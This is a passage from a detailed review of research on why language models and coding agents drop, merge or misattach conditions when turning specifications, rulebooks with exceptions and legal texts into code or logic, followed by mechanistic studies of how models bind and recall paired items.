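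This experiment therefore raises the number of requirements and the difficulty together, while keeping the program's behaviour constant and the document's length nearly constant. Difficulty seems to explain most of the decline. A database requirement affects almost every operation of the service, whereas the rules for different products in a returns policy hardly affect each other.

Models sometimes omit a stated condition even in very short tasks. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on writing database commands in six situations, each of which could violate one of six rules. The prompt stated all six rules, and each model tried each situation five times. In 4 of the 60 attempts, the code had no protection at all. In several cases the model pointed out the danger in its reply but didn't fix the code, so it had evidently noticed the condition.

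Models are also more likely to ignore conditions that go against how they usually write code. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models almost always met ordinary requirements such as the choice of programming language. They failed more often when they had to avoid a common pattern, such as writing a web page's styling into the code instead of a separate file. Ten of the 47 failures came from conflicting requirements, including a task that demanded both a separate styling file and a single output file. No program can satisfy both, so that failure was the fault of the person who wrote the prompt.

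### Tests that can't tell AND from OR

People often ask models to write tests from a requirements document, partly to catch mistakes like these. This seems to get harder as each requirement involves more conditions, according to one widely quoted set of figures. *From Requirements to Test Cases* (Medeshetty et al., 2025) extracted test cases from requirements for the small computers that control a vehicle's parts. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Orimoloye and Reza, 2026), a review of 26 studies, reports that accuracy was 95% when a requirement involved one signal, 75% with up to four, and 60% with more than four.

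These figures come from an extractor that followed fixed linguistic rules, so its errors can't come from attention, training or anything else specific to language models. The requirements differed in how many signals they contained, and sentences with more signals are probably longer and more complicated too. The result shows that dense requirements are also hard for a simple program, so a similar decline in a language model isn't necessarily caused by how language models work.

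Orimoloye and Reza also compared six language models, including GPT-4 Omni, Gemini and Claude, on 25 requirements. On average, 97% of the tests ran, and they covered 79% of the decisions and 78% of the individual conditions. They averaged only 44% on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter measure that requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. No model averaged more than 50.2% on MC/DC.

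The electronics condition in the returns policy shows why the stricter measure matters. A return must be within 14 days and unopened. The table compares the correct program with three wrong ones:

| Return of electronics | Correct | OR instead of AND | Time limit only | Unopened only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, unopened | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Day 20, opened | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
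| Day 20, unopened | refuse | **accept** | refuse | **accept** |
| Day 10, opened | refuse | **accept** | **accept** | refuse |

The tests in the first two rows produce both outcomes and make each condition true once and false once, so they reach 100% on the two weaker measures. Yet all three wrong programs pass them. MC/DC requires the first, third and fourth rows, which catch every mistake in the table. If a model writes both the program and the tests, even tests based on a correct reading of the policy can miss a wrong connective or an omitted condition.

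The low MC/DC averages show only that the tests for the same 25 requirements scored lower on a stricter measure. Orimoloye and Reza read them as a sign that language models struggle with complex requirements, but the averages don't separate simple requirements from complex ones. The models are also several generations old.

### Longer specifications or harder problems?

If longer specifications produce worse code, the effect should appear when models write whole programs from written descriptions. In *VerilogMonkey*, Niu, Du and colleagues (2025) collected about 200 such problems in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and had six models try each up to 512 times. They sorted the problems by the length of a human-written solution and put them in groups of fifteen. Models usually solved problems with solutions under 64 tokens on the first attempt. They did worse on solutions of 64 to 1,024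 tokens, though repeated attempts helped a lot, and beyond that length they seldom succeeded at all.

The models never saw the solutions, so the length measured here is that of the code they had to write, and the result is not evidence that long documents cause errors. Niu and colleagues use solution length as a measure of difficulty. They compare the length of specifications only between three collections of problems, and the collections with longer specifications also have longer solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 75% of the problems at the first attempt in the collection with the shortest specifications, 70% in the middle one and 48% in the one with the longest. This comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, whereas Du and colleagues did so by padding the same Python problems with filler.

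With up to 512 attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rates rose to 95%, 84% and 54%. If it had failed on the hardest collection because it forgot a different condition each time, at least one of 512 attempts should usually have included everything. The rate on that collection rose by only six points, so most of those failures probably have a more persistent cause, such as misunderstanding the specification or not knowing how to build the circuit. Difficulty also varied for reasons other than size. In the easiest collection, models did worse on problems that involve logic diagrams and similar mathematical material, although Niu and colleagues don't consider these especially complex.

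### When a longer document helps

A program must still meet its conditions when someone deletes them from its description. Shortening the document, which is the obvious advice from these studies, can therefore remove information the model needs. If the returns policy says only that the shop accepts returns "within a reasonable time", the model has to guess what number to write after `days <=`.

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with real open-source projects. They wrote a full requirements document for each project and several vaguer versions, then used the same tests to score what agents built from each. On the 50 smaller projects where they compared the versions, the vaguest request averaged 273 tokens and the full document 6,170. Agents given a vague request could ask up to 16 questions of a simulated customer, who answered from prepared records.

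The full document gave the best results for four of the six models, even though it was about 23 times as long and stated many more conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 were the exceptions, and partial increases in detail didn't always help. The experiment increased the length and the number of stated conditions together but kept the number of tested conditions the same. For most models, then, the benefit of knowing the conditions outweighed any harm from the longer text, though some of the benefit may come from the worked examples in the full document.

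Peng and colleagues also tried attaching all of an agent's questions and answers to the vague request before the agent started work. The same four models did worse with this than with the full document. The agents may not have asked about everything, and scattered answers are probably also harder to use than one organised text. More information didn't reliably produce better software, either. When GLM-5.1 could ask 24 questions instead of 16, it learned more of the hidden requirements, but its score fell from 37.4% to 34.4%.

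Changing the form of the information helped far more. Peng and colleagues placed ready-made example tests in GLM-5.1's working folder. The agent's score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it could already get the same examples by asking and it learned slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. Running an example immediately shows the agent that a condition is missing or wrong, which a sentence in a document can't do. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for a system called CodeSpec. On complex tasks, CodeSpec passed 71.8% of the time when a computer could check the architecture rules and 43.8% when the rules were text.

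Extra detail in a prompt can also improve one measure while worsening another. In *From What to How* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 wrote acceptance tests, which check whether software does what a customer asked for. When the prompt included example inputs and outputs, the share of compiled tests that the software passed rose from 95% to 99%, but the share of tests that compiled fell from 99% to 95%. About 94% of all tests compiled and passed in both cases, so the examples did not increase the share of usable tests.

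On the full set of 480 projects, where agents started from the vague request, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests, at 38.2%. In 387 of its projects at least one test produced the wrong output, and in 120 at least one produced no output although the other tests ran. Depending on the model, between 1 and 13 projects passed every test.

Newer models still struggle when they have the whole document from the start. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a long development document for a harness, the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its permissions and memory. The document combines features from 12 existing products. Each model built the software three times, and 328 tests checked whether it followed the document. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 53%, and the weakest model scored 27%. The study didn't vary the document's length, so these scores don't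 show what makes the task hard.

Ge and colleagues also guard against a problem like the empty specifications. One of their tests checks that the software doesn't reveal a file from outside the user's folder. Software that can't read files at all would pass, so for tests like this they add a control that confirms the feature works.

Failures clustered around features that affect many parts of the software, and the better programs tended to handle each such feature in fewer places. The gift rule in the returns policy, for example, applies to every product, so a program can check it once at the end or repeat it in the branches for electronics and clothing. If the rule is in every branch, the model has to add it again each time the shop adds a product.

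## What happens when the document is a rulebook with exceptions?

Exceptions are probably the hardest conditions to keep separate. They repeat much of the wording of the rule they limit, and their effect depends on which rule they attach to. Suppose a museum has these three rules:

1. All visitors pay for entry.
2. Children under 12 enter free.
3. Children under 12 who come with a school group pay for entry.

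Rule 3 is an exception to rule 2, which is an exception to rule 1. It shares "children under 12" with rule 2 and "pay for entry" with rule 1, so only the school group is new. A program for these rules needs one line, but two wrong lines look much like the correct one:

```python
pays = not (age < 12 and not school_group)  # correct
pays = not (age < 12 or school_group)       # rule 3 read as an exception to rule 1
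pays = not (age < 12)                       # rule 3 omitted
```

| Visitor | Correct | Rule 3 attached to rule 1 | Rule 3 omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult alone | pays | pays | pays |
| Child of 10 with parents | free | free | free |
| Child of 10 with a school group | pays | **free** | **free** |
| Pupil of 15 with a school group | pays | **free** | pays |

The program that attaches rule 3 to rule 1 tests for both age and school groups, so a reviewer who only checks that each condition is present will find them all. Each exception reverses the result of the one before it, so a model that drops an exception gives the opposite of the right answer where it applies. Few visitors come with a school group, though, so both wrong programs give the right answer for most visitors.

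### Chains of exceptions

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eight models on 225 short cases, though not every model on every case. The models received the full rules and a list of facts, and had to decide whether a person qualified or an insurer had to pay. All three researchers work for Aethis, which develops software for such decisions, so they have an interest in showing that language models make mistakes in them.

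Ninety-nine of the cases concern two requirements for British citizenship, which people can meet in several ways. Another 68 apply an invented law on spacecraft crews, which contains a chain of exceptions:

- Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
- Applicants with 1,000 flight hours are exempt regardless of age or mission.

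Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 decided all the citizenship cases correctly. On the spacecraft law, the two Claude models got about one case in ten wrong. The number of facts can't explain the difference, since the English-language requirement for citizenship involves 12 facts per person and the spacecraft law 11. But Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, so the error rates on that law are higher than they would be for typical cases.

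Simpson and colleagues found that most models merged the exemption for age with the one for flight hours, and treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. In all three attempts, for example, both Claude models refused a 59-year-old without a licence who had 1,000 flight hours.

Opus 4.6 also refused a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 flight hours who applied for an orbital mission. This applicant didn't need an exemption because they met the ordinary requirement. The model seems to have refused because the age exemption didn't apply, without checking the ordinary requirement.

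Simpson and colleagues describe two patterns of failure. In exemption anchoring, the model identifies that someone fails the ordinary requirement but gives too little weight to the exemptions. In exception chain collapse, it gets the nested "unless" clauses wrong. The benchmark scores only the final decision, so it doesn't show how often each pattern occurs.

The remaining 58 cases apply an invented insurance policy for building projects, which has an even longer chain of exceptions. The insurer never pays to repair a defective part. It pays for damage the defect causes to other property, but not for damage that builders cause in order to reach the defect. On projects worth at least £100 million, it covers this access damage unless the defect is in the design. On projects worth at least £500 million, it covers access damage even for design defects.

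Simpson and colleagues repeated many of the tests a month later, with the same prompt and the same model names:

| Share of cases decided correctly | Spacecraft, March 2026 | Spacecraft, April 2026 | Insurance, March 2026 | Insurance, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | not tested | 96.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 100% | not tested | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 98.5% | not tested | 100% |
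| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 88.2% | not tested | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 79.3% | 87.8% |

The April insurance test included 16 extra cases. Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes in score to unannounced updates to the models. In March, Opus 4.6 failed the same seven spacecraft cases in all 70 further attempts, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

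The strongest models now handle chains of this length, and newer ones are probably better. Simpson and colleagues therefore wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 decided all 20 correctly when set to reason a little before answering, and 19 at its default setting, with no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18.

Both Claude models and GPT-5.4 at its default setting failed the same case, about access damage on a £200 million project. They granted cover because the project was large enough, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition, so the rule for large projects never applied.

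Telling a model about the problem didn't help overall. When Simpson and colleagues instructed Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently, it wrongly refused four spacecraft applicants instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20, up from none. Some of the 20 had 499 flight hours instead of 500, and others relied on the age exemption for an orbital mission. The model got better at applying exceptions but worse at applying their limits. Simpson and colleagues tried only one such prompt in detail, so a better one may exist.

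### A separate branch for each route

Aethis's software avoids these errors by turning the rules into a formula, in which each way of qualifying is a separate branch. For the spacecraft law, the formula is

$$\text{qualifies} = A \lor (B \land \neg C) \lor D$$

Here *A* means the applicant has 500 hours and a licence, *B* means they are 60 or over, *C* means they are applying for an orbital mission, and *D* means they have 1,000 hours. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ stand for "or", "and" and "not". For the 59-year-old, *A* and *B* are false but *D* is true, so the applicant qualifies.

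The software evaluates each branch separately, so a failed branch can't make another one fail, and one true branch is enough. The orbital restriction affects only the age exemption because it appears only in that branch. Path2Spec similarly keeps a program's branches separate.

The formula may still misstate the law, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. In their system, a language model writes the formulas. If the model mistakenly makes the exemption for experienced pilots depend on age, the software will refuse every young pilot who relies on the exemption. Moving the decision into software turns many possible reading errors into one, which people can look for before anyone uses the system.

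The software got all 225 cases right, but this is little evidence that a model can write the formulas, because people wrote them for this test. The same formulas also determined which answers counted as correct.

A second, more informative test used nine tasks from LegalBench, an established collection of legal questions. One model wrote the formulas for the tasks, and another extracted the facts of each case. This system got 95.7% of 47 questions about hearsay evidence right, while three models that answered directly got between 74.5% and 85.1%. But Simpson and colleagues had used the test questions while refining their guidance for this task, so the result may be too favourable. On six tasks picked at random, which mostly involve classifying a single clause, the system's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance.

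### Five relevant rules among 200

The spacecraft law is short and concerns only one decision. In a long rulebook, a model must also find the rules that matter for a case. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from 200 simple if-then rules taken from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries.

Yu and colleagues used a model to make each of 200 rules more complicated over five rounds, for example by adding a requirement, an exception or a conflicting rule that takes priority. The average rule grew from 18 words to 71. They then created 96 scenarios, each depending on five of the rules. The tested models received all the rules, answered a question about the scenario and cited the rules they had used. A judge model scored the answers out of 100 on criteria such as applying rules correctly and reaching the right conclusion.

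Yu and colleagues tested 11 models with reasoning switched off where possible, which probably lowered the scores. GPT-5.5 scored highest (53.8) when all five rules came from the same kind of source, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest (50.3) when the rules came from different kinds of source.

Models correctly applied only 34.6% of the rules with an added exception, the lowest figure for any of the six kinds of change. But the gap was small, with an average of about 36% for rules that the model had turned into their opposite and 42.7% for rules with an added conflict, the easiest kind. A rule also counted as failed if the answer never cited it, so these figures combine omissions with misreadings.

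Scores generally fell as Yu and colleagues added rules that had nothing to do with the scenario. They tested this with three models, and MiniMax-M2.7 declined most clearly:

| MiniMax-M2.7 | Only the 5 relevant rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant rules cited | 84.8% | 58.5% |
| Cited rules applied correctly | 56.2% | 45.3% |
| Overall score | 40.5 | 25.4 |

Adding rules also made the input longer, from roughly 350 words of rules to 14,000, so this test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of rules. But even with only the five relevant rules, the model scored just 40.5 out of 100. Adding the other 195 lowered its score by far less than the 59.5 points it had already lost.

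Yu and colleagues illustrate three kinds of failure:

- **A missing rule.** One rule turns the findings about a plan into definite duties to pay premiums and make up missing funds. The model applied several other rules but omitted this one, and concluded that the duties were still undecided.
- **A reversed exception.** Unpaid fees earn interest unless a written agreement to postpone payment is in force. The scenario contains only an email promising a draft, so interest is due. The model noticed that there was no agreement but concluded that this prevented interest.
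- **A conclusion not carried forward.** Under one rule, a corrected disclosure removes the need to notify anyone or escalate the matter. Two later rules depend on this result. The model reached it correctly, then applied the later rules as if it hadn't.

Only the missing rule is an omission. In the other two cases, the model found the relevant rule but got its effect wrong. This seems common, because even among answers that cited all five relevant rules, about two thirds applied at least one incorrectly.

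Scenarios were also harder when rules depended on each other's results. The average score was 68 when the longest chain of reasoning had two steps, 40 with three and 31 with four. The number of steps therefore seems to matter a lot, even when the number of relevant rules stays at five.

### Translating laws into logic

Researchers who translate laws into formal logic can see merged conditions directly, because they check the rules a model writes as well as the decisions that follow from them. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models translate 22 passages about complaints from Australia's consumer code for telecoms companies. Some models joined conditions with "and" where the code has "or", even though the prompt told them to write alternatives as separate rules. Horner and colleagues don't count these errors.

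In one passage, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three other clauses. If a model joined these alternatives with "and", the company would need the customer's consent even after complying with all three clauses. One translation of the passage included the four exceptions that allow a company to close a complaint but omitted the general ban on closing one.

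Horner and colleagues also compared giving the models one passage at a time with giving them all 22 at once. In the second case, the models often merged important facts into a single rule where the code needed separate ones. Experts had written 52 rules for the same passages, which serve as the answer key:

| Model | Rules written, one passage at a time | Rules written, all at once | Expert rules matched, one passage at a time | Expert rules matched, all at once |
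|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 31 | 31 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 36 | 32 | 29 |
| o4-mini | 51 | 47 | 30 | 36 |

This is one of the few direct observations that models merge more conditions when they handle more at once, but o4-mini matched more expert rules when it saw everything together. The cause may be the number of rules the models had to write in one response. The text covers only part of one chapter, so its length is unlikely to be the cause.

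Models can also put a condition in the wrong part of a rule. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an attempt to translate Article 6 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into a programming language for legal rules. The article lists the grounds, such as consent, on which organisations may process personal data. A version of ChatGPT wrote a main rule for each ground and sub-rules to explain it, and legal experts checked the results.

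The experts couldn't see why some conditions ended up in the main rule and others in sub-rules. ChatGPT put the requirement that an organisation can prove consent in the main rule, put the requirement that people can withdraw consent in a sub-rule, and omitted the requirement to ask for consent in clear language. The GDPR's general principles apply to all processing, but ChatGPT made compliance with them a condition of processing data under a contract and didn't consistently add that condition to the other grounds. A program built from such rules could enforce the principles for contracts and ignore them elsewhere.

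Another sub-rule overstated an exception. Under the GDPR, tying consent to an unrelated service is one reason to doubt that people gave it freely. ChatGPT turned this into a sufficient reason and dropped the words "inter alia" ("among other things"). The study covers one article and one model, so it shows types of error but not how common they are.

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, found that models do well on conditions that trigger a rule but fail on narrow exceptions. They attribute most failures to how models generalise the law's concepts, and few to errors of logic. In their system, a single satisfied exception cancels the whole rule, so if a model words an exception slightly too broadly, the rule will fail in cases where it should apply, even though the logic is sound.

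### Comparing translations by their decisions

People usually check a law that has been translated into logic by reading the translation, but a wrong connective, such as "or" in place of "and", is easy to overlook. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, instead search for cases on which two translations of the same law disagree. They had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law into trees. Each tree starts from a legal conclusion, such as "this contract term is unfair", and splits it into conditions joined by "and", "or" or their negations.

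The comparison has three steps:

1. A model works out which conditions in the different trees mean the same thing. This gives any two trees a common set of yes-or-no facts.
2. A solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true, looks for combinations of facts on which the two trees reach different conclusions. It reduces each combination to the fewest facts that guarantee a disagreement.
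3. A model turns selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

One of these stories exposed a merge. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the consumer and the supplier didn't negotiate it individually. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 gave two ways to establish this: either the supplier drafted the term in advance, or it can't prove that negotiation took place. Kimi K2.5 listed the same two conditions but required both:

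| Drafted in advance | Supplier can't prove negotiation | Either condition is enough | Both conditions required |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | not negotiated | not negotiated |
| yes | no | not negotiated | **negotiated** |
| no | yes | not negotiated | **negotiated** |
| no | no | negotiated | negotiated |

Someone reading Kimi's tree would find both conditions, correctly worded and in a plausible place. The tree would also pass a check for missing conditions, since its only mistake is an "and" where there should be an "or". The merged returns program is hard to spot for a similar reason.

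The solver found the combination in which the supplier hadn't drafted the term in advance but couldn't prove negotiation. In the story built from it, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer has no say in the wording, and the manager can't prove any negotiation. The clause is unfair under the first reading but not under Kimi's. A lawyer can tell from the story that Kimi's answer is wrong, without reading any logic.

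Vernie and Grabmair also found that trees with similar structures can give different decisions. They compared 304 pairs of trees that shared enough conditions, and about half of the pairs disagreed on at least one case. The proportion of structure two trees shared was almost unrelated to the number of disagreements (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

Disagreement between models doesn't always mean that one made a mistake. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models read this as a general exception for law enforcement, while four others applied it only to lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators also disagree on this point. The method can show that two models attach an exception differently, but a lawyer has to decide which reading is right.

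The method also depends on models. Vernie and Grabmair used Claude Opus 4.6 to match the conditions, and it sometimes failed to match ones they thought meant the same thing. They didn't systematically check whether the stories faithfully reflect the solver's results.

The solver finds only disagreements between translations, so it misses errors that they all share. GLM-5.1 was right about the gym clause, but both it and Kimi misread another part of the same article. They treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, but the directive gives it only as one case in which a term counts as non-negotiated.

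## Why do separate conditions get merged?

Kimi K2.5's reading of the directive on unfair contract terms included both conditions and got only the link between them wrong. The same kind of mistake can happen with a much simpler document. To turn the returns policy into a correct program, a model needs the two products, the two time limits and the binding between each limit and its product. Without the binding, its program could still mention both products and both limits but pair them incorrectly.

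Researchers mostly study binding with short lists of made-up pairs, such as people and their favourite foods. These lists are far simpler than a policy, but they let researchers change one thing at a time and look inside the model to see how it reached an answer.

### How a model links a limit to a product

Each token in a model has an activation, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. When the model reads "14 days", attention copies information about "electronics" from the earlier token, so the activation of "14" comes to represent something like "time limit for electronics". Later, when the model has to fill in a number after `days <=`, attention compares the information needed at that position with the information in each earlier token's activation.

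This lookup returns a weighted average. Each earlier token *j* has a key *k*<sub>j</sub>, which determines what matches it, and a value *v*<sub>j</sub>, the information it passes on. The current token has a query *q*, and the result of the lookup is

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where *d* is the length of the keys. Suppose a query for the electronics limit scores 6 against the electronics key and 2 against the clothing key. The weights are then 98% and 2%, and the model gets the right limit almost pure. If the two keys are so similar that the scores are 6 and 5.5, the weights are 62% and 38%. The model won't write 20 days as a result, because the values are lists of numbers that encode the limits, not the limits themselves. But later layers receive a blend and have to work out which limit to use.

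Dhayalkar (2026) argues in *Attention as Binding* that this kind of blurring explains why models confuse variables when they reason. The argument is purely theoretical. Real models also run many such lookups in parallel, so one blurred result needn't lead to a wrong answer.

### Three ways to find the other half of a pair

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied the lookup in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The models read lists of people and what they love, and then answered a question about one of them. Earlier research, mostly on lists of two or three pairs, had concluded that models find the answer by its place in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three mechanisms:

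- The positional mechanism uses the place of the pair. If the question is about the fourth person, it returns the fourth food.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. If the question is about Tim, it finds the pair that contains "Tim" and returns the other half.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer's own token.

The reflexive mechanism exists because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes before "tea", so it can't hold information about tea. If the model is asked who loves tea, searching for a name labeled "tea" will therefore fail. The model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea" and follows it later. Similarly, a policy that says "within 14 days, customers may return electronics" puts the limit before the product.

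In an ordinary list, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of texts like these:

| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

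They ran the model on both texts, then reran it on the original text with the activation of the last token replaced by the one from the second text. They made the replacement at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, when the activation encodes how to find the answer but not yet the answer itself. The model then applied the second text's search method to the original list, and its output showed which method that was. "Jam" means it went by position, since the second question was about the second pair. "Ale" means it looked for Ann, "pie" means it followed the pointer, and "tea" means the replacement had no effect.

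With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. There, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms took over, and many of the remaining answers came from groups next to the correct position. The activations that encode middle positions overlap, increasingly so as the list grows, so position identifies a neighbourhood in the list instead of one group.

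Gur-Arieh and colleagues put this into a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

*i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the *w* terms are learned weights. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of exactly one group. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and its width σ is largest in the middle of the list. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions matched the output of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, at 0.95. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

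If the same holds for policies, a model finds a condition in the middle of a long policy mainly by its wording. That should work well for "clothing" and "electronics", but it may work less well for "electronics", "opened electronics" and "electronics bought as gifts", whose wording overlaps. This is an extrapolation, because every item in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists was different.

The replacement also makes the three mechanisms conflict, which they don't do in normal use. Without any intervention, Gemma 2 2B answered 98% of questions correctly on one of the tasks. Imprecise information about position therefore seems to leave the model less protected against errors without causing them by itself.

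### More pairs or a longer text?

Lists with more groups are also longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the effect of length by padding lists of 3 to 19 groups with neutral sentences until they were as long as the list of 20. The padded lists behaved much like their unpadded versions, so the number of groups mattered far more than the length. But with much heavier padding of 10,000 tokens between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

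In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) measured how often models give wrong answers when similar items interfere with one another. They borrowed the design from research on human memory, where people find it harder to recall the latest item if they have learned similar ones before. The models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as visual art, tools and landforms. Each category received 3 to 400 successive words, mixed in with updates to other categories, and the model had to give the latest word for each. A policy that a shop has amended several times poses a similar problem if the old deadlines are still in the text.

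Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates *u*:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \log u$$

So accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. It fell more slowly in larger models, while the size of the context window made no difference. With few updates, wrong answers were usually words that came just before the latest one. With more updates, the models gave much older words, and eventually words that had never appeared in the stream.

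Longer values made the task even harder. With 20 updates per category, every model scored below 40% when each value was ten words long instead of one. A condition such as "within 14 days, unopened and with a receipt" is closer in length to a ten-word value than to a one-word value.

In the test of updates, the stream grew longer as updates were added, so Wang and Sun also ran a version with a fixed length. The stream always had 46 categories with 125 or 350 updates each, but the model had to report on anywhere from 1 to 46 categories. Accuracy fell along nearly the same line as when the stream grew. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it tracked two categories and less than 5% of the time when it tracked all 46.

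This rules out input length as the cause of the decline. Wang and Sun attribute the decline to interference, but the number of older, competing words per category also stayed the same throughout. The number of categories the model had to handle at once did change, which also made its answer longer. This is like the difference between asking a model for the clothing deadline and asking it to write the whole returns program.

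Telling models to forget earlier updates hardly helped. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake question and answer partway through, as if the earlier updates belonged to a finished task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45.

### Do newer models still confuse similar items?

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025 and concluded that weak resistance to interference is inherent to transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models and asked for either the first or the latest word in each category. The average accuracy for the latest word fell from 94% with 3 words per category to 3% with 300. Chattaraj and Raj also give each model a score for the whole range. The table converts these scores to percentages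 of the maximum, which makes them average accuracies on a logarithmic scale:

| Model | First word | Latest word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 21% |
| o1 | 99% | 12% |

The figures are rough. For example, GPT-5's 99% for the first word doesn't fit the 38% accuracy that Chattaraj and Raj list for the same model with 300 words. But the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the others is too large to come from rounding, and is hard to reconcile with a limit built into all transformers. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the eight-needle test is also evidence against such a limit, though that test has far fewer than 300 competing items.

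Chattaraj and Raj also classified the wrong answers. When they asked for the latest word, 56% of errors were older words from the same category and only 0.7% were words from a different one. This seems to count against the idea that interference makes a model give clothing the electronics deadline, since so few errors mixed up two items. However, a model can easily rule out a landform as the answer to a question about visual art, while "14 days" is a plausible deadline for clothing.

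### Two links on one word

In many policies, a single word belongs to two conditions. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a sentence that reverses the roles for drinks. The word "food" must be linked both to Alice preparing and to Bob consuming. A policy with the same structure would let members exchange and guests return electronics, but let members return and guests exchange clothing.

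The models had to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with the next word, without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable. A model that stored only one link per word and guessed the other would score 75%, so a model can score above 50% without understanding the sentence.

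When Bogdan and Lindsey wrote the same facts as four separate sentences, most models were almost always right. Scores also rose considerably when the sentence put the object first, so that each person's name could have its own link. All three versions contained the same facts, so the difficulty came from attaching two links to one word. Of the tests described here, this one is the closest to a merge, because the models confuse two complete statements that share a part.

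Bogdan and Lindsey expected to study how a model stores two links on one word, but the open models they could examine internally failed at the task. In simpler lists of characters, they found that Qwen3-32B keeps information about two characters on the same token. When it reads about Bob, its activations also contain the trait of Alice, the character before him, in a different format. The model uses this copy to work out who came after Alice or whether two neighbours have opposite traits. But its answer to a question such as who is tall changed only when they altered Alice's own tokens, not when they altered the copy on Bob's.

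### When a model holds the right value and doesn't use it

A model may therefore answer wrongly because it has lost the link, or because it still holds the link somewhere but outputs something else. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked for the second kind of failure in small open models. Their text assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler after each, and asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word a dozen times to make the wrong answer more likely.

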